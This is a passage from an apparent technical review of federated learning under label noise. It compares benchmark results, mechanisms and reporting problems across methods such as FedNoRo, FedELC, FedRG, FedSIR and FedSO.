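In the main experiments, ten of 100 clients train in each round, for five local epochs. Training lasts 120 rounds on images and 60 on text. Jiang and colleagues simulate four noise patterns: symmetric noise with rates that rise across clients from 0 to 0.4, symmetric noise with rates that rise from 0 to 0.8, pair flips with rates from 0 to 0.4, and a mixture in which half the clients have symmetric noise and half have pair flips. They combine each pattern with three uneven data splits (shards, and Dirichlet splits with parameters of 1.0 and 0.5), which makes twelve settings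 per dataset.

Most results are F-scores (%) for the global model on correctly labelled test images, averaged over the last ten rounds and three runs. They measure how well the model classifies images, not how many noisy clients or wrong labels a method found.

### Successes and failures on CIFAR-10

With symmetric noise, some of the CIFAR-10 scores were:

| Method | Five shards, 0–0.4 | Five shards, 0–0.8 | Dirichlet 0.5, 0–0.4 | Dirichlet 0.5, 0–0.8 |
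|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.1 | 38.7 | 62.7 | 44.5 |
| symmetric cross-entropy | 59.4 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 53.2 |
| Co-teaching | 64.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 43.6 |
| DivideMix | 53.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 | 48.1 |
| FedRN | 50.3 | 42.9 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
| FedNoRo | 57.0 | 41.5 | 71.3 | 57.3 |
| FedELC | 59.8 | 44.0 | 71.6 | 57.7 |

FedNoRo and FedELC, which compare clients class by class, beat FedAvg by 9 to 13 points on the Dirichlet split. But both scored below FedAvg with five shards per client and noise up to 0.4.

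One possible reason is the logit adjustment that both methods use. A client with five shards has images of at most five classes. Symmetric noise gives some of these images labels from the other five classes. These labels are all wrong, and because they are rare on that client, logit adjustment puts more weight on fitting them. With pair flips, which introduce labels from fewer of the missing classes, both methods beat FedAvg on the shards.

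DivideMix and FedRN, which fit mixtures to the losses of individual samples, beat FedAvg in only three of the twelve settings, the three with noise rates up to 0.8. At lower noise rates, they probably lost more by discarding correct labels than they gained by removing wrong ones.

FedRN's result is surprising because the method had beaten FedAvg in all four CIFAR-10 settings with symmetric noise in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which also used 100 clients and noise rates that rise from client to client. Jiang and colleagues gave each client one neighbour, whereas Kim and colleagues used two in their main results.

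FedELC and FedNoRo, the two most successful detectors, both have first authors who also worked on FNBench and would know how to run their own methods well. However, the FNBench group also developed FedLSR and published very poor results for it on CIFAR-100.

### A hundred classes instead of ten

Counting the settings in which each method scored higher than FedAvg shows how much the number of classes matters:

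| Method | CIFAR-10, out of 12 | CIFAR-100, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| symmetric cross-entropy | 4 | 3 |
| Co-teaching | 4 | 12 |
| DivideMix | 3 | 4 |
| FedRN | 3 | 0 |
| FedNoRo | 9 | 10 |
| FedELC | 11 | 9 |

Co-teaching scored highest of all eighteen methods in six of the CIFAR-100 settings. On the Dirichlet 0.5 split with symmetric noise up to 0.4, it scored 46.3, compared with 40.3 for FedNoRo, 39.6 for FedAvg and 27.8 for FedRN. RoFL and FedLSR scored between 1 and 8 in every CIFAR-100 setting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that RoFL's centroids are hard to learn for 100 classes when the data is uneven and mislabelled.

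Co-teaching needs an estimate of the noise rate, and Jiang and colleagues used 0.2 throughout. This helped Co-teaching in nine of the twelve settings, where noise rates rose evenly from 0 to 0.4 and so averaged 0.2 across the federation. In the other three settings, the average was 0.4, and DivideMix or FedELC had the best score.

FedNoRo performed well, even though with 100 classes its mixture model has far too many parameters to fit to 100 clients. Either the detector still worked, or the rest of FedNoRo's training made up for the detector's mistakes. The F-scores are consistent with both explanations.

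### Human errors, shop labels and news articles

With the human labelling errors of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the scores were:

| Method | 10N, even | 10N, shards | 10N, Dirichlet 0.5 | 100N, even | 100N, shards | 100N, Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.4 | 64.1 | 73.0 | 57.2 | 44.2 | 55.6 |
| FedProx | 87.7 | 68.8 | 79.2 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 54.4 |
| Co-teaching | 84.4 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
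| DivideMix | 75.7 | 48.7 | 56.5 | 40.9 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| FedRN | 75.6 | 48.5 | 46.7 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 27.4 |
| FedNoRo | 87.1 | 77.1 | 81.4 | 55.6 | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| FedELC | 87.6 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.0 |

On the even splits, FedAvg beat all seventeen other methods on both datasets, even though about 40% of every client's labels were wrong. But FedNoRo and FedELC gained 13 to 14 points over FedAvg on the CIFAR-10N shards, probably again because of logit adjustment. On the Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10N, FedProx achieved two thirds of FedELC's gain, although it has no step for detecting wrong labels.

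Co-teaching lost its lead on CIFAR-100N, where it scored below FedAvg on every split. Its assumed noise rate of 0.2 was half the true rate in this test, which may explain part of the drop.

For Clothing1M, Jiang and colleagues divided the million images at random into 100 equal parts. They started from a pretrained network, trained five clients per round for 40 rounds and reported the best test accuracy (%) instead of the F-score:

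| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoFL | 71.8 |
| FedELC | 71.6 |
| FedNoRo | 70.5 |
| DivideMix | 70.1 |
| FedCorr | 69.9 |
| FedAvg | 69.3 |
| FedRN | 68.6 |

All the methods scored within 5 points of one another. RoFL scored highest, although it had been among the worst on CIFAR-100. Each client has 10,000 random images, so the class mix is nearly the same across clients and each class has plenty of examples. RoFL's centroids need both. FedCorr beat FedAvg by 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 in Xu and colleagues' own experiments.

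The text dataset, AG News, has 120,000 news articles in four classes. Jiang and colleagues did not run DivideMix or FedRN on it because both were designed for images, so this comparison does not test mixtures fitted to sample losses. With symmetric noise up to 0.4, symmetric cross-entropy scored 65.4, FedNoRo 65.1, FedAvg 63.1 and FedELC 61.1. FedELC scored below FedAvg under three of the four noise patterns and slightly above it under the fourth, mixed noise.

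Co-teaching's scores on text, between 59 and 63, should be read with some caution because Jiang and colleagues report the better network for methods that have two. On text, the two networks differed by about 10 to 20%, and without correctly labelled test data, a user could not tell which was better.

### Robust aggregation rules

Robust aggregation was developed for federations in which a few participants send faulty or malicious models. Krum adds up the distances from each model to its nearest neighbours and makes the model with the smallest total the new global model. The median rule takes the middle value of every weight separately. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging. The fourth rule is the geometric median, which MaskedOptim also uses. With symmetric noise, the F-scores were:

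| Rule | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5, 0–0.4 | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5, 0–0.8 | CIFAR-100, 20 shards, 0–0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary average (FedAvg) | 62.7 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| geometric median | 64.3 | 46.1 | 33.0 |
| median | 63.4 | 47.5 | 11.0 |
| trimmed mean | 59.7 | 41.0 | 24.4 |
| Krum | 27.6 | 19.6 | 1.5 |

Krum did worst because it keeps only one client's model per round and discards the other nine. The median's drop on CIFAR-100 probably has a similar cause. A client with 20 shards has at most 20 of the 100 classes, so on average no more than two of the ten models in a round have trained on any given class. If those two change a weight and the other eight do not, the median stays the same.

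The geometric median was the safest of the four, but it beat the ordinary average in only half of the CIFAR-10 settings. These rules treat an unusual model as a bad one, and uneven classes across clients make models unusual even when every label is correct. Krum and the trimmed mean also need an estimate of the share of bad clients, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.3, but no such share exists when noise rates rise gradually from client to client.

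### The missing warm-up period

When a model is trained on a single dataset, the memorisation effect shows up as test accuracy that rises to a peak and then falls. Jiang and colleagues looked for the same curve in federated training on CIFAR-10. They found it when the data was split evenly and all clients had the same noise rate, but not when noise rates differed between clients, whether the split was even or uneven. They conclude that the memorisation effect does not always hold in federated learning and can't fully explain the damage from wrong labels.

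The curve measures how well the global model classifies correctly labelled test images. A loss mixture depends on wrong labels having higher losses than correct ones on a particular client when that client fits the mixture. The curve therefore does not show that loss mixtures fail under those conditions.

A client's model can memorise wrong labels while the global model's test accuracy is rising. Suppose nine clients have only correct labels and half of the tenth client's labels are wrong. The global model's test accuracy may rise in every round because most of the training labels are correct, but the tenth client's model can still memorise its wrong labels during local training. Its losses would then separate correct from wrong labels well in early rounds and poorly in later ones, and the global test accuracy would not reveal this change.

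A test curve without a peak could instead mean that noisy clients damage the model from the first round, and that the losses never separate the labels well. A direct test would record each client's losses on correct and wrong labels and compute the AUC after every round. Tam and colleagues came closest to this when they tracked F-scores while developing FedCoop. The F-scores fell during training when clients used their own models.

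The finding matters for choosing the length of the warm-up because a server could not rely on a fall in accuracy to decide when to stop. Even with a trusted test set, it may never see one. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed 20% of the rounds as the warm-up for several methods, including FedRN.

### Dimensional collapse

Jiang and colleagues offer a second explanation for the damage. They measured how much the final global model's feature vectors for the test images vary in each direction. With more label noise, the variation was concentrated in fewer directions (dimensional collapse), which leaves less room to tell classes apart.

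Dimensional collapse can occur even if wrong labels raise the dimension of a client's predictions, as FedCorr expects, because the two are measured differently. The LID score describes the neighbourhood of each prediction on a client's training data, whereas dimensional collapse concerns the overall spread of the global model's features on test data. Predictions can scatter locally while the features as a whole use fewer directions.

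As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises correlations between features:

$$L_{\text{SVD}} = \frac{1}{d^2} \lVert K \rVert_F^2$$

where $K$ is the correlation matrix of the features in a mini-batch, $d$ is the number of features, and $\lVert K \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $K$. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise up to 0.4, this raised FedAvg's score from 73.4 to 75.7 and Co-teaching's from 72.9 to 77.8. FedNoRo and FedELC hardly changed. FedAvg with the extra term therefore scored higher than either of them, without trying to detect any wrong labels.

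### Batch size, network and training budget

Some ordinary training choices affected the scores more than the choice of method. On the Dirichlet 1.0 split of CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise up to 0.4, changing the number of samples per mini-batch gave these F-scores:

| Method | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.5 | 73.4 | 64.3 |
| Co-teaching | 79.7 | 73.0 | 66.3 |
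| FedRN | 76.2 | 67.5 | 52.7 |
| FedNoRo | 78.3 | 73.3 | 69.1 |

FedNoRo led FedAvg by 5 points with large batches and trailed it by 1 point with small ones. A client with 500 images takes 80 training steps per round with batches of 32 but only 20 with batches of 128, so the models in the last column were trained much less. FedRN's deficit shrank from 12 points to 3 as the number of steps grew. Too little training may therefore explain part of its poor performance in the main results, which use batches of 64.

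The choice of network also affects the scores. With ResNet-50, the largest of the three networks tested, FedNoRo scored 74.3, FedAvg 71.3 and FedRN 42.1. Jiang and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers and say that careful tuning could improve some methods.

Comparisons that give every method the same number of rounds can also be unfair, because some methods do less training per round. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) compares its new method with FedNoRo and FedCorr using equal numbers of rounds, clients and local epochs. FedCorr trains only one client per round during pre-processing, so it gets less training from those rounds. When Zhong and colleagues reran FedCorr, each pre-processing iteration took 20 rounds, and the whole procedure took 600. Xu and colleagues' original FedCorr schedule for CIFAR-10 used 10,000 client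 updates, about eight times the 1,200 in FNBench's image experiments.

Jiang and colleagues did not test how the share of clients taking part in each round affects the ranking of the methods. This share could matter for FedRN, because a client trains once in ten rounds on average and its stored model is often out of date when a neighbour uses it. Tsai and colleagues found that including clients with few classes raised final accuracy but slowed convergence. A short benchmark may therefore favour methods that exclude such clients, even if those methods would rank lower in a longer one.

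### FedNoisy and small federations

*FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested nine methods with only ten clients. Each client had three of the ten classes in MNIST or CIFAR-10, or five of the 14 in Clothing1M. FedNoRo was among the most accurate methods on Clothing1M but did worse than plain FedAvg on the other two datasets.

The simulated noise in these tests suited FedNoRo badly because there was no group of clean clients to find. Either every client's labels came from a pool with 40% errors, or each client had its own noise rate between 30% and 50%. In the second case, labels were also swapped only among the classes each client had. Seven of the ten values in each loss vector were then missing, so FedNoRo mostly compared filled-in values.

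FedNoisy also includes three versions of Arazo and colleagues' mixture method, run separately on each client. Liang and colleagues gave each method points based on its accuracy rank in each test, with fewer points being better. Symmetric cross-entropy had 7 points, Co-teaching 8, the three mixture versions 10 to 12, mixup alone 12, FedNoRo 17 and plain FedAvg 18. Arazo and colleagues' method already includes mixup, so fitting the mixture improved its score little or not at all, and it made local training much slower.

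Uneven classes also changed which type of noise did more harm. With an even split and a shared noise rate of 40%, FedAvg reached 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise and 57.9% under pair flips. With three classes per client, it reached 33.0% under symmetric noise and 44.1% under pair flips. A method that handles pair flips well on a single dataset may therefore still do poorly under symmetric noise, which can be the harder type in a federation.

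*Federated learning with noisy labels* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists inadequate benchmarks as one of the field's four main problems. It compares FedNoisy and FNBench on six criteria, such as the range of methods and the variety of noise, but the criteria do not include whether a benchmark measures detection.

### Medical images with real disagreements

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on a different task, outlining tumours and other structures in medical images. The noisy labels were real outlines, drawn by a single annotator in five datasets and by a program in the sixth. The clean labels came from an expert or a consensus of several annotators. Two of the four specialised methods, FedCorr and FedA3I, use mixtures. FedA3I's server fits a two-component mixture to separate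 clients that draw outlines too large from those that draw them too small.

The Dice score measures overlap as twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. These are the scores (%) when some clients had only noisy labels and the others only clean ones, which is the situation FedCorr was designed for:

| Images | Clients | FedAvg | FedCorr | FedA3I | FedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
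| lung CT | 4 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| retina | 3 | 89.0 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 88.8 |
| prostate tissue | 3 | 32.4 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 32.1 |
| mouse tumours | 5 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| tumours, MR | 4 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 79.8 |
| breast, MR | 4 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 |

FedCorr beat FedAvg on two of the six datasets and FedA3I on one. FedSelect, which ranked first overall, uses no mixture model. It learns which samples to train on using data that each client holds back.

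With three to five clients, the server has at most five scores to fit a mixture with five parameters, so FedCorr is unlikely to find the noisy clients. It also lowered performance when every label was clean, scoring 82.2 on the retina images compared with 93.2 for FedAvg. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Bujotzek and colleagues searched several values for each method's main settings, though they chose one set for all six datasets. FedCorr's best results came on the prostate images, where the annotators disagreed so much that the consensus itself is doubtful.

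IOP-FL, which adapts the model to each client, was the only method with a statistically significant advantage over FedAvg in Dice score across about 13,000 paired cases, and the average gain was just 0.3 points.

### Reproducing a loss-based client weighting

Zhu and Kaggie reproduced RHFL+, a method in which clients with different networks learn from one another's predictions on a public dataset. RHFL+ gives more influence to clients whose losses are low and falling quickly, and less to clients whose models change a lot. The official code did not include the methods RHFL+ had been compared with, so Zhu and Kaggie implemented them. The code also added errors to the public dataset, which the published method assumes is clean, and Zhu and Kaggie removed these errors.

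In tests on CIFAR-10, an older, simpler weighting that ignores how much the model changes was more accurate than the newer one in three of four settings. The differences were all below 0.6 points. Compared with no weighting, both methods gained less than 1 point in three settings and about 6 points in the fourth. Most of the 6-point gain came from one client, whose model reached only 61.4% accuracy without weighting, while two of the other three clients' models were close to 80% or above.

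## Judging labels by features and held-out predictions

Most of the detectors in the benchmarks start from a training loss. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *FedRG* that a high loss can come from a wrong label, but also from a correct label on a rare kind of image or on one that looks unlike other clients' images. Kang, Hu and Li make much the same objection in *FedLID*. Peng and colleagues add that a low loss is ambiguous too, because the model may have memorised a wrong label.

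Suppose a model gives the recorded labels of two images a probability of 20% each, so both have a loss of 1.6. One label is wrong and the other is a correct label from a rare class. If the model keeps training on both labels, it may eventually give each a probability of 95%. Both losses are then 0.05, so the loss can't distinguish the wrong label from correct ones.

To measure how much models memorise wrong labels, Peng and colleagues trained two federated models, each on a different half of every client's data. The model that had trained on a wrong label predicted that label 36.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 59.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% and 0.6% for the model that had not. Both models had trained for 60 rounds of five local epochs, so there would be less memorisation when a filter runs once after a short warm-up. FedRN and FedDiv, however, keep filtering until the end of training.

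Kang and colleagues replace the loss with the LID of each sample's features, whereas FedCorr uses one LID score per client. On MNIST, the LID of mislabelled samples fell at first and then rose again, while that of correctly labelled samples stayed low. FedLID therefore computes

$$a = -\ln \frac{\text{current LID}}{\text{lowest LID so far}}$$

and replaces the labels with the lowest values of $a$. A sample whose LID fell to 3 and climbed back to 6 has $a = -0.69$, while one still at its lowest LID has $a = 0$.

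With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 20% of labels changed to easily confused classes, FedLID reached 66.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FedAvg reached 65.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. FedCorr and FedDiv, which both filter by loss, reached only 36.9% and 36.2%. These results are stronger evidence against FedCorr and FedDiv than for LID.

### How FedRG works

FedRG learns features before it uses any labels, then checks whether each label suits its image's features.

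1. The clients jointly train a network with SimCLR, an existing self-supervised method. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image. It trains the network to give them similar features, and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones. FedRG scales the features to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere.
2. Each client fits a mixture model to its own points, which groups similar images into clusters.
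3. For each recorded class $c$, the client computes the share $\beta_{c,g}$ of its samples that lies in each cluster $g$.
4. It scores each sample by how well its clusters match those of its recorded class.
5. It fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to 1 minus the score and flags the samples in the higher component.
6. It trains on all samples with symmetric cross-entropy. For flagged samples, it adds a loss that first passes the model's prediction through the client's estimated noise transition matrix.

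The mixture in step 2 has the density

$$f(z) = \lambda_0\, u + \sum_{g} \lambda_g\, C_g\, e^{\kappa_g\, \mu_g \cdot z}$$

where $z$ is a point on the sphere and the weights $\lambda_0, \lambda_1, \dots$ add up to 1. The constant $u$ is a uniform density, which takes up images that fit no cluster. Each cluster $g$ has a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is highest at the centre $\mu_g$ and falls off faster when $\kappa_g$ is larger, and $C_g$ scales its total probability to 1. If $\gamma_{i,g}$ is the probability that sample $i$ belongs to cluster $g$, the score of a sample with recorded class $c$ is

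$$s_i = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \beta_{c,g}\, \gamma_{i,g}$$

When the two altered copies of an image have dissimilar features, FedRG makes its cluster probabilities more even.

The features in step 1 don't depend on the labels, but the shares in step 3 do. Suppose a client has 500 cats and 500 dogs, which form one cluster each, and 40% of each class is labelled as the other. Then 60% of the samples labelled cat are in the cat cluster, so a correct cat label scores 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. If the client instead has 100 cats and 1,000 dogs, with the same rate of mislabelling, the samples labelled cat are 60 cats and 400 dogs, so a correct cat label scores 0.13 and a wrong one 0.87.

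An uneven class mix can therefore mislead FedRG as well. To limit this, the client computes the shares only from samples it currently considers clean. This helps if the client's early decisions are mostly right, but reinforces them if they are mostly wrong.

### Noise confined to a client's own classes

Wen and colleagues tested FedRG with ten clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and 40% wrong labels on every client. In their globalized setting, all clients share one noise transition matrix. In the localized setting, each client has its own matrix, and a label can only change to another class that the client holds:

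$$T_k(j \mid i) = 0 \quad \text{if client } k \text{ has no images of class } j$$

Localized noise removes a clue that Xu and colleagues' procedure leaves in the data: labels from classes the client lacks. It also concentrates the errors. On a client with only two classes, symmetric noise and pair flips are the same.

Test accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Symmetric, localized | Symmetric, globalized | Pair flip, localized | Pair flip, globalized |
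|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 34.2 | 42.6 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| symmetric cross-entropy | 55.0 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| FedCorr | 39.2 | 35.8 | 40.4 | 36.8 |
| FedNoRo | 43.4 | 40.1 | 46.7 | 43.7 |
| FedELC | 40.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| FedRG | 60.0 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 64.9 |

FedRG led in all four settings. Under symmetric noise, symmetric cross-entropy came within 4 to 5 points of it without detecting noisy clients or mislabelled samples. Under pair flips, the next-best methods were two general federated methods, MOON at 51.7% with localized noise and FedSAM at 59.0% with globalized noise.

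Some of the published figures look unreliable. Five baselines, including MOON, each have the same accuracy, precision and F-score to two decimal places under localized and globalized symmetric noise, which is very unlikely if the runs were separate. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, FedRG has a precision of 42.9% and an F-score of 68.8% under pair flips. If both are averages over the classes, the F-score could be at most 60% with that precision.

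Wen and colleagues also directly compared detection of wrong labels on very uneven data. The loss-based filter flagged many correct labels as wrong, and FedRG separated correct from wrong labels better. They present these results as charts without stating detection rates, so it is hard to judge how much of the accuracy gain came from detection.

Peng and colleagues' later experiments suggest that FedRG's clusters, filter and transition matrices together add about 2 points to what pretraining and a robust loss achieve. A network pretrained without labels and then trained with symmetric cross-entropy alone reached 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on CIFAR-100. FedRG reached 83.7% and 64.6%.

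### How FedSIR compares classes within a client

FedSIR looks for noisy clients, on the principle that wrong labels make a client's classes resemble one another. Each client trains for five epochs on its own data, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and computes the features of its images. It then stacks the features of each recorded class into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the class's dominant direction $v_c$, the one along which the features are strongest overall. The similarity of two classes is

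$$S_{c,c'} = |v_c \cdot v_{c'}|$$

The server fits its Gaussian mixture to two numbers per client, the averages of $S$ and $S^2$ over all pairs of the client's classes.

Suppose all cat features point in one direction and all dog features in another, 60 degrees apart. With correct labels, the similarity between the two classes' dominant directions is $\cos 60° = 0.5$. If the client swaps 20% of the labels, each dominant direction turns 7 degrees towards the other, and the similarity rises to 0.69. With 40% swapped, the directions are only 19 degrees apart, and the similarity is 0.94.

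The score also depends on which classes a client has. If a client has two kinds of animal whose features are only 46 degrees apart, its similarity is 0.69 even when every label is correct. The network has also trained on the labels being judged, although five epochs at a low learning rate give it little time to memorise them.

The clients in the clean group then help to correct the others.

1. For each class, they send the dominant direction and 12 residual directions, which describe the remaining variation within the class.
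2. The server combines these into one set of references per class.
3. A noisy client finds the class whose dominant direction best matches an image's features, and the class whose residual directions match them least.
4. If both are the same class, it becomes the new label. Otherwise the client keeps the recorded label.

The clients repeat this correction every 20 rounds. Otherwise, they train much as in FedNoRo, with logit adjustment, distillation and distance-aware aggregation. When a client has only one image of a class, the directions raise the same privacy problem as class centroids.

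### FedSIR's results

*FedSIR* reports tests with ten clients and symmetric noise only. Accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Dirichlet 0.1, 40% noise | Dirichlet 0.1, 80% | Dirichlet 0.5, 40% | Dirichlet 0.5, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 | 62.4 |
| FedCorr | 60.6 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| FedNoRo | 76.6 | 76.8 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| FedELC | 78.2 | 78.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
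| FedSIR | 78.4 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

FedNoRo and FedELC both detect noisy clients by their per-class losses. FedSIR led them by at most 3 points, and FedELC was slightly ahead in one of the four settings. On CIFAR-100, FedSIR beat both, again by at most 3 points.

These accuracies come without a client-detection rate and cannot substitute for one, because FedSIR must gain from something besides handling wrong labels. On the most uneven split, it scored higher with noisy labels than FedAvg did with correct labels on all ten clients (76.3%). The extra gain probably comes from logit adjustment.

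Another baseline excluded the clients identified as noisy. It has a single accuracy per split for all seven noise rates from 30% to 90%, so the same clients must have been excluded each time. Either the detector was right at every rate, or this baseline used the true groups. The number of clean clients is also uncertain, because the text gives 3 for the most uneven split and 5 for the least uneven, but the results table reverses these numbers.

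Relabelling helped mainly under heavy noise. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and three clean clients, removing relabelling lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.0% at 90% noise, but made almost no difference at 30% noise.

### Out-of-fold predictions in FedSO

FedSO, a method by Peng and colleagues, still uses a model's predictions as evidence, but takes them from a model that never trained on the label being judged.

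1. The clients pretrain a network on their images without labels.
2. Each client splits its data into two halves, or folds, A and B. Duplicate images, and all scans of one patient, stay together.
3. The clients train one model on all the A folds and another on all the B folds, both with FedAvg. These two models are the teachers.
4. Each client runs the A teacher on its B fold and the B teacher on its A fold. The results are out-of-fold predictions.
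5. From these predictions and its recorded labels, each client estimates its class frequencies and its own noise transition matrix.
6. It combines all three to compute each label's trust, the probability that the label is correct.
7. The clients train the final model, the student, on all the original labels, and multiply each sample's loss by its trust.

Training a teacher across clients also helps when clients make different errors. If one client always labels dogs as cats, a model trained only on its data would learn that rule, but other clients' labels would weaken the rule's effect on a shared model.

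Step 5 uses expectation-maximisation, starting from equal class frequencies and a matrix in which half of all labels are correct. FedSO keeps every diagonal entry of the matrix at 0.5 or above. Without this limit, the algorithm could converge to a solution in which two classes have swapped names.

Step 7 needs no replacement labels. Peng and colleagues prove that if each trust value is the true probability that the sample's label is correct, the expected weighted loss equals the expected loss on correctly labelled samples alone, up to a constant factor.

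### From a prediction to the trust in a label

Let $q_c$ be the teacher's probability for class $c$, $m_c$ its average probability for that class, $\pi_c$ the share of class $c$ in the client's data, and $T_{cj}$ the probability that the client records an image of class $c$ as $j$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with recorded label $j$ belongs to class $c$ is proportional to

$$\frac{q_c}{m_c}\, \pi_c\, T_{cj}$$

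Dividing by $m_c$ removes the class frequencies on which the teacher trained, and multiplying by $\pi_c$ puts in the client's own. The trust $w$ is this probability for $c = j$. Dividing the term for $c = j$ by the sum of all the others gives the odds that the label is correct:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{q_j}{1-q_j} \times \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\frac{\pi_j}{m_j}\, T_{jj}}{\sum_{c \neq j} \frac{q_c}{1-q_j}\, \frac{\pi_c}{m_c}\, T_{cj}}$$

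The odds that a recorded label $j$ is correct are the teacher's odds for class $j$ times a factor $\lambda$ that depends on the client. This factor is large if the client usually labels class $j$ correctly and rarely gives label $j$ to samples from the other classes to which the teacher assigns high probability.

In an example with 100 classes, 40% of each class's labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other 99 classes. The client's class frequencies match the teacher's average, so $\pi_c / m_c = 1$. Then $T_{jj} = 0.6$ and $T_{cj} = 0.4/99 = 0.00404$, so $\lambda = 148.5$. If the teacher gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05, its odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying by 148.5 gives odds of 7.8 and a trust of 0.89.

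A probability of 0.05 counts in favour of the label because it is five times what a teacher with no information about the image would give. That teacher would give each class a probability of 0.01, which the formula would turn into a trust of 0.6, the share of correct labels. For the label to be wrong, the client would have had to pick, out of 99 wrong labels, one to which the teacher also gives an above-chance probability.

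If the client instead gives all mislabelled images of a class the same wrong label, the trust depends on where the teacher puts the remaining 95%:

| Client's errors | Share of the other 95% on a class the client mislabels as $j$ | $\lambda$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| spread over 99 classes | all | 148.5 | 0.89 |
| one wrong label per class | all | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| one wrong label per class | a tenth | 15 | 0.44 |
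| one wrong label per class | none | unlimited | 1.00 |

The formula is unreliable when the teacher has trained on the label. If the teacher has partly memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.5, the trust in that label becomes 0.993 when errors are spread over 99 classes.

### Testing both kinds of prediction

Peng and colleagues compared out-of-fold predictions with in-sample ones, which come from the teacher that trained on the label. They used each either directly as the trust or through the formula, and counted a label as accepted if its trust was at least 0.5. On CIFAR-100, with 20 clients and 40% wrong labels on each, the results were:

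| Prediction | How it sets the trust | Wrong labels accepted (%) | Correct labels rejected (%) | AUC | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-sample | directly | 25.2 | 19.4 | 0.864 | 65.0 |
| in-sample | formula | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.920 | 63.3 |
| out-of-fold | directly | 0.1 | 70.9 | 0.934 | 61.4 |
| out-of-fold | formula | 8.4 | 11.7 | 0.965 | 68.0 |

With equal weights for all samples, the student reached 62.4%. Using out-of-fold predictions directly gave 61.4%, because it rejected most of the correct labels. The formula accepted many of these labels and raised accuracy to 68.0%. On in-sample predictions, the formula lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 63.3%, because it accepted nearly every wrong label. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 with smaller differences, from 85.5% to 87.8%.

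FedSO found 92% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-100 (recall), and about 84% of the labels it rejected were wrong (precision). The AUC can mislead here because it measures only how labels rank, while training uses the trust values themselves. The formula improved the AUC of in-sample predictions because wrong labels still ranked somewhat lower, but nearly all of them received a trust close to 1.

The in-sample rows are the closest in this experiment to a loss filter, since the loss is the negative logarithm of the same probability. However, they use teachers at the end of training. Peng and colleagues tried shorter training only for out-of-fold predictions, so the table does not show how a loss filter applied early in training would have compared.

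### FedSO and fifteen baselines

Eight of the baselines appeared in earlier sections or in FNBench, and FedRG is the ninth. INCV and Confident Learning come from single-dataset training and use held-out predictions to select labels. FedBeat and FedEFC estimate noise transition matrices. FedNed steers the global model away from the predictions of extremely noisy clients, and FedLTF pretrains without labels and then fine-tunes. The table gives accuracy (%), or average recall across classes for the brain scans, over the last ten rounds.

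| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Brain scans | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8 | 40.7 | 26.7 | 69.1 | 50.9 |
| FedProx | 71.8 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 67.3 | 50.1 |
| symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8 | 54.6 | 29.5 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| Co-teaching | 75.6 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 54.8 |
| INCV | 72.9 | 42.4 | 31.9 | 75.9 | 44.3 |
| Confident Learning | 78.9 | 22.2 | 28.9 | 77.2 | 34.2 |
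| FedCorr | 76.0 | 51.8 | 23.4 | 72.8 | 54.7 |
| FedNoRo | 66.9 | 42.5 | 29.4 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| FedRN | 77.7 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 74.4 | 53.5 |
| FedELC | 76.5 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 70.2 | 48.8 |
| FedBeat | 76.7 | 48.6 | 21.5 | 66.6 | 52.6 |
| FedNed | 72.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 69.1 | 50.8 |
| FedEFC | 66.1 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 62.0 | 46.8 |
| FedLTF | 47.5 | 21.8 | 30.5 | 60.9 | 23.4 |
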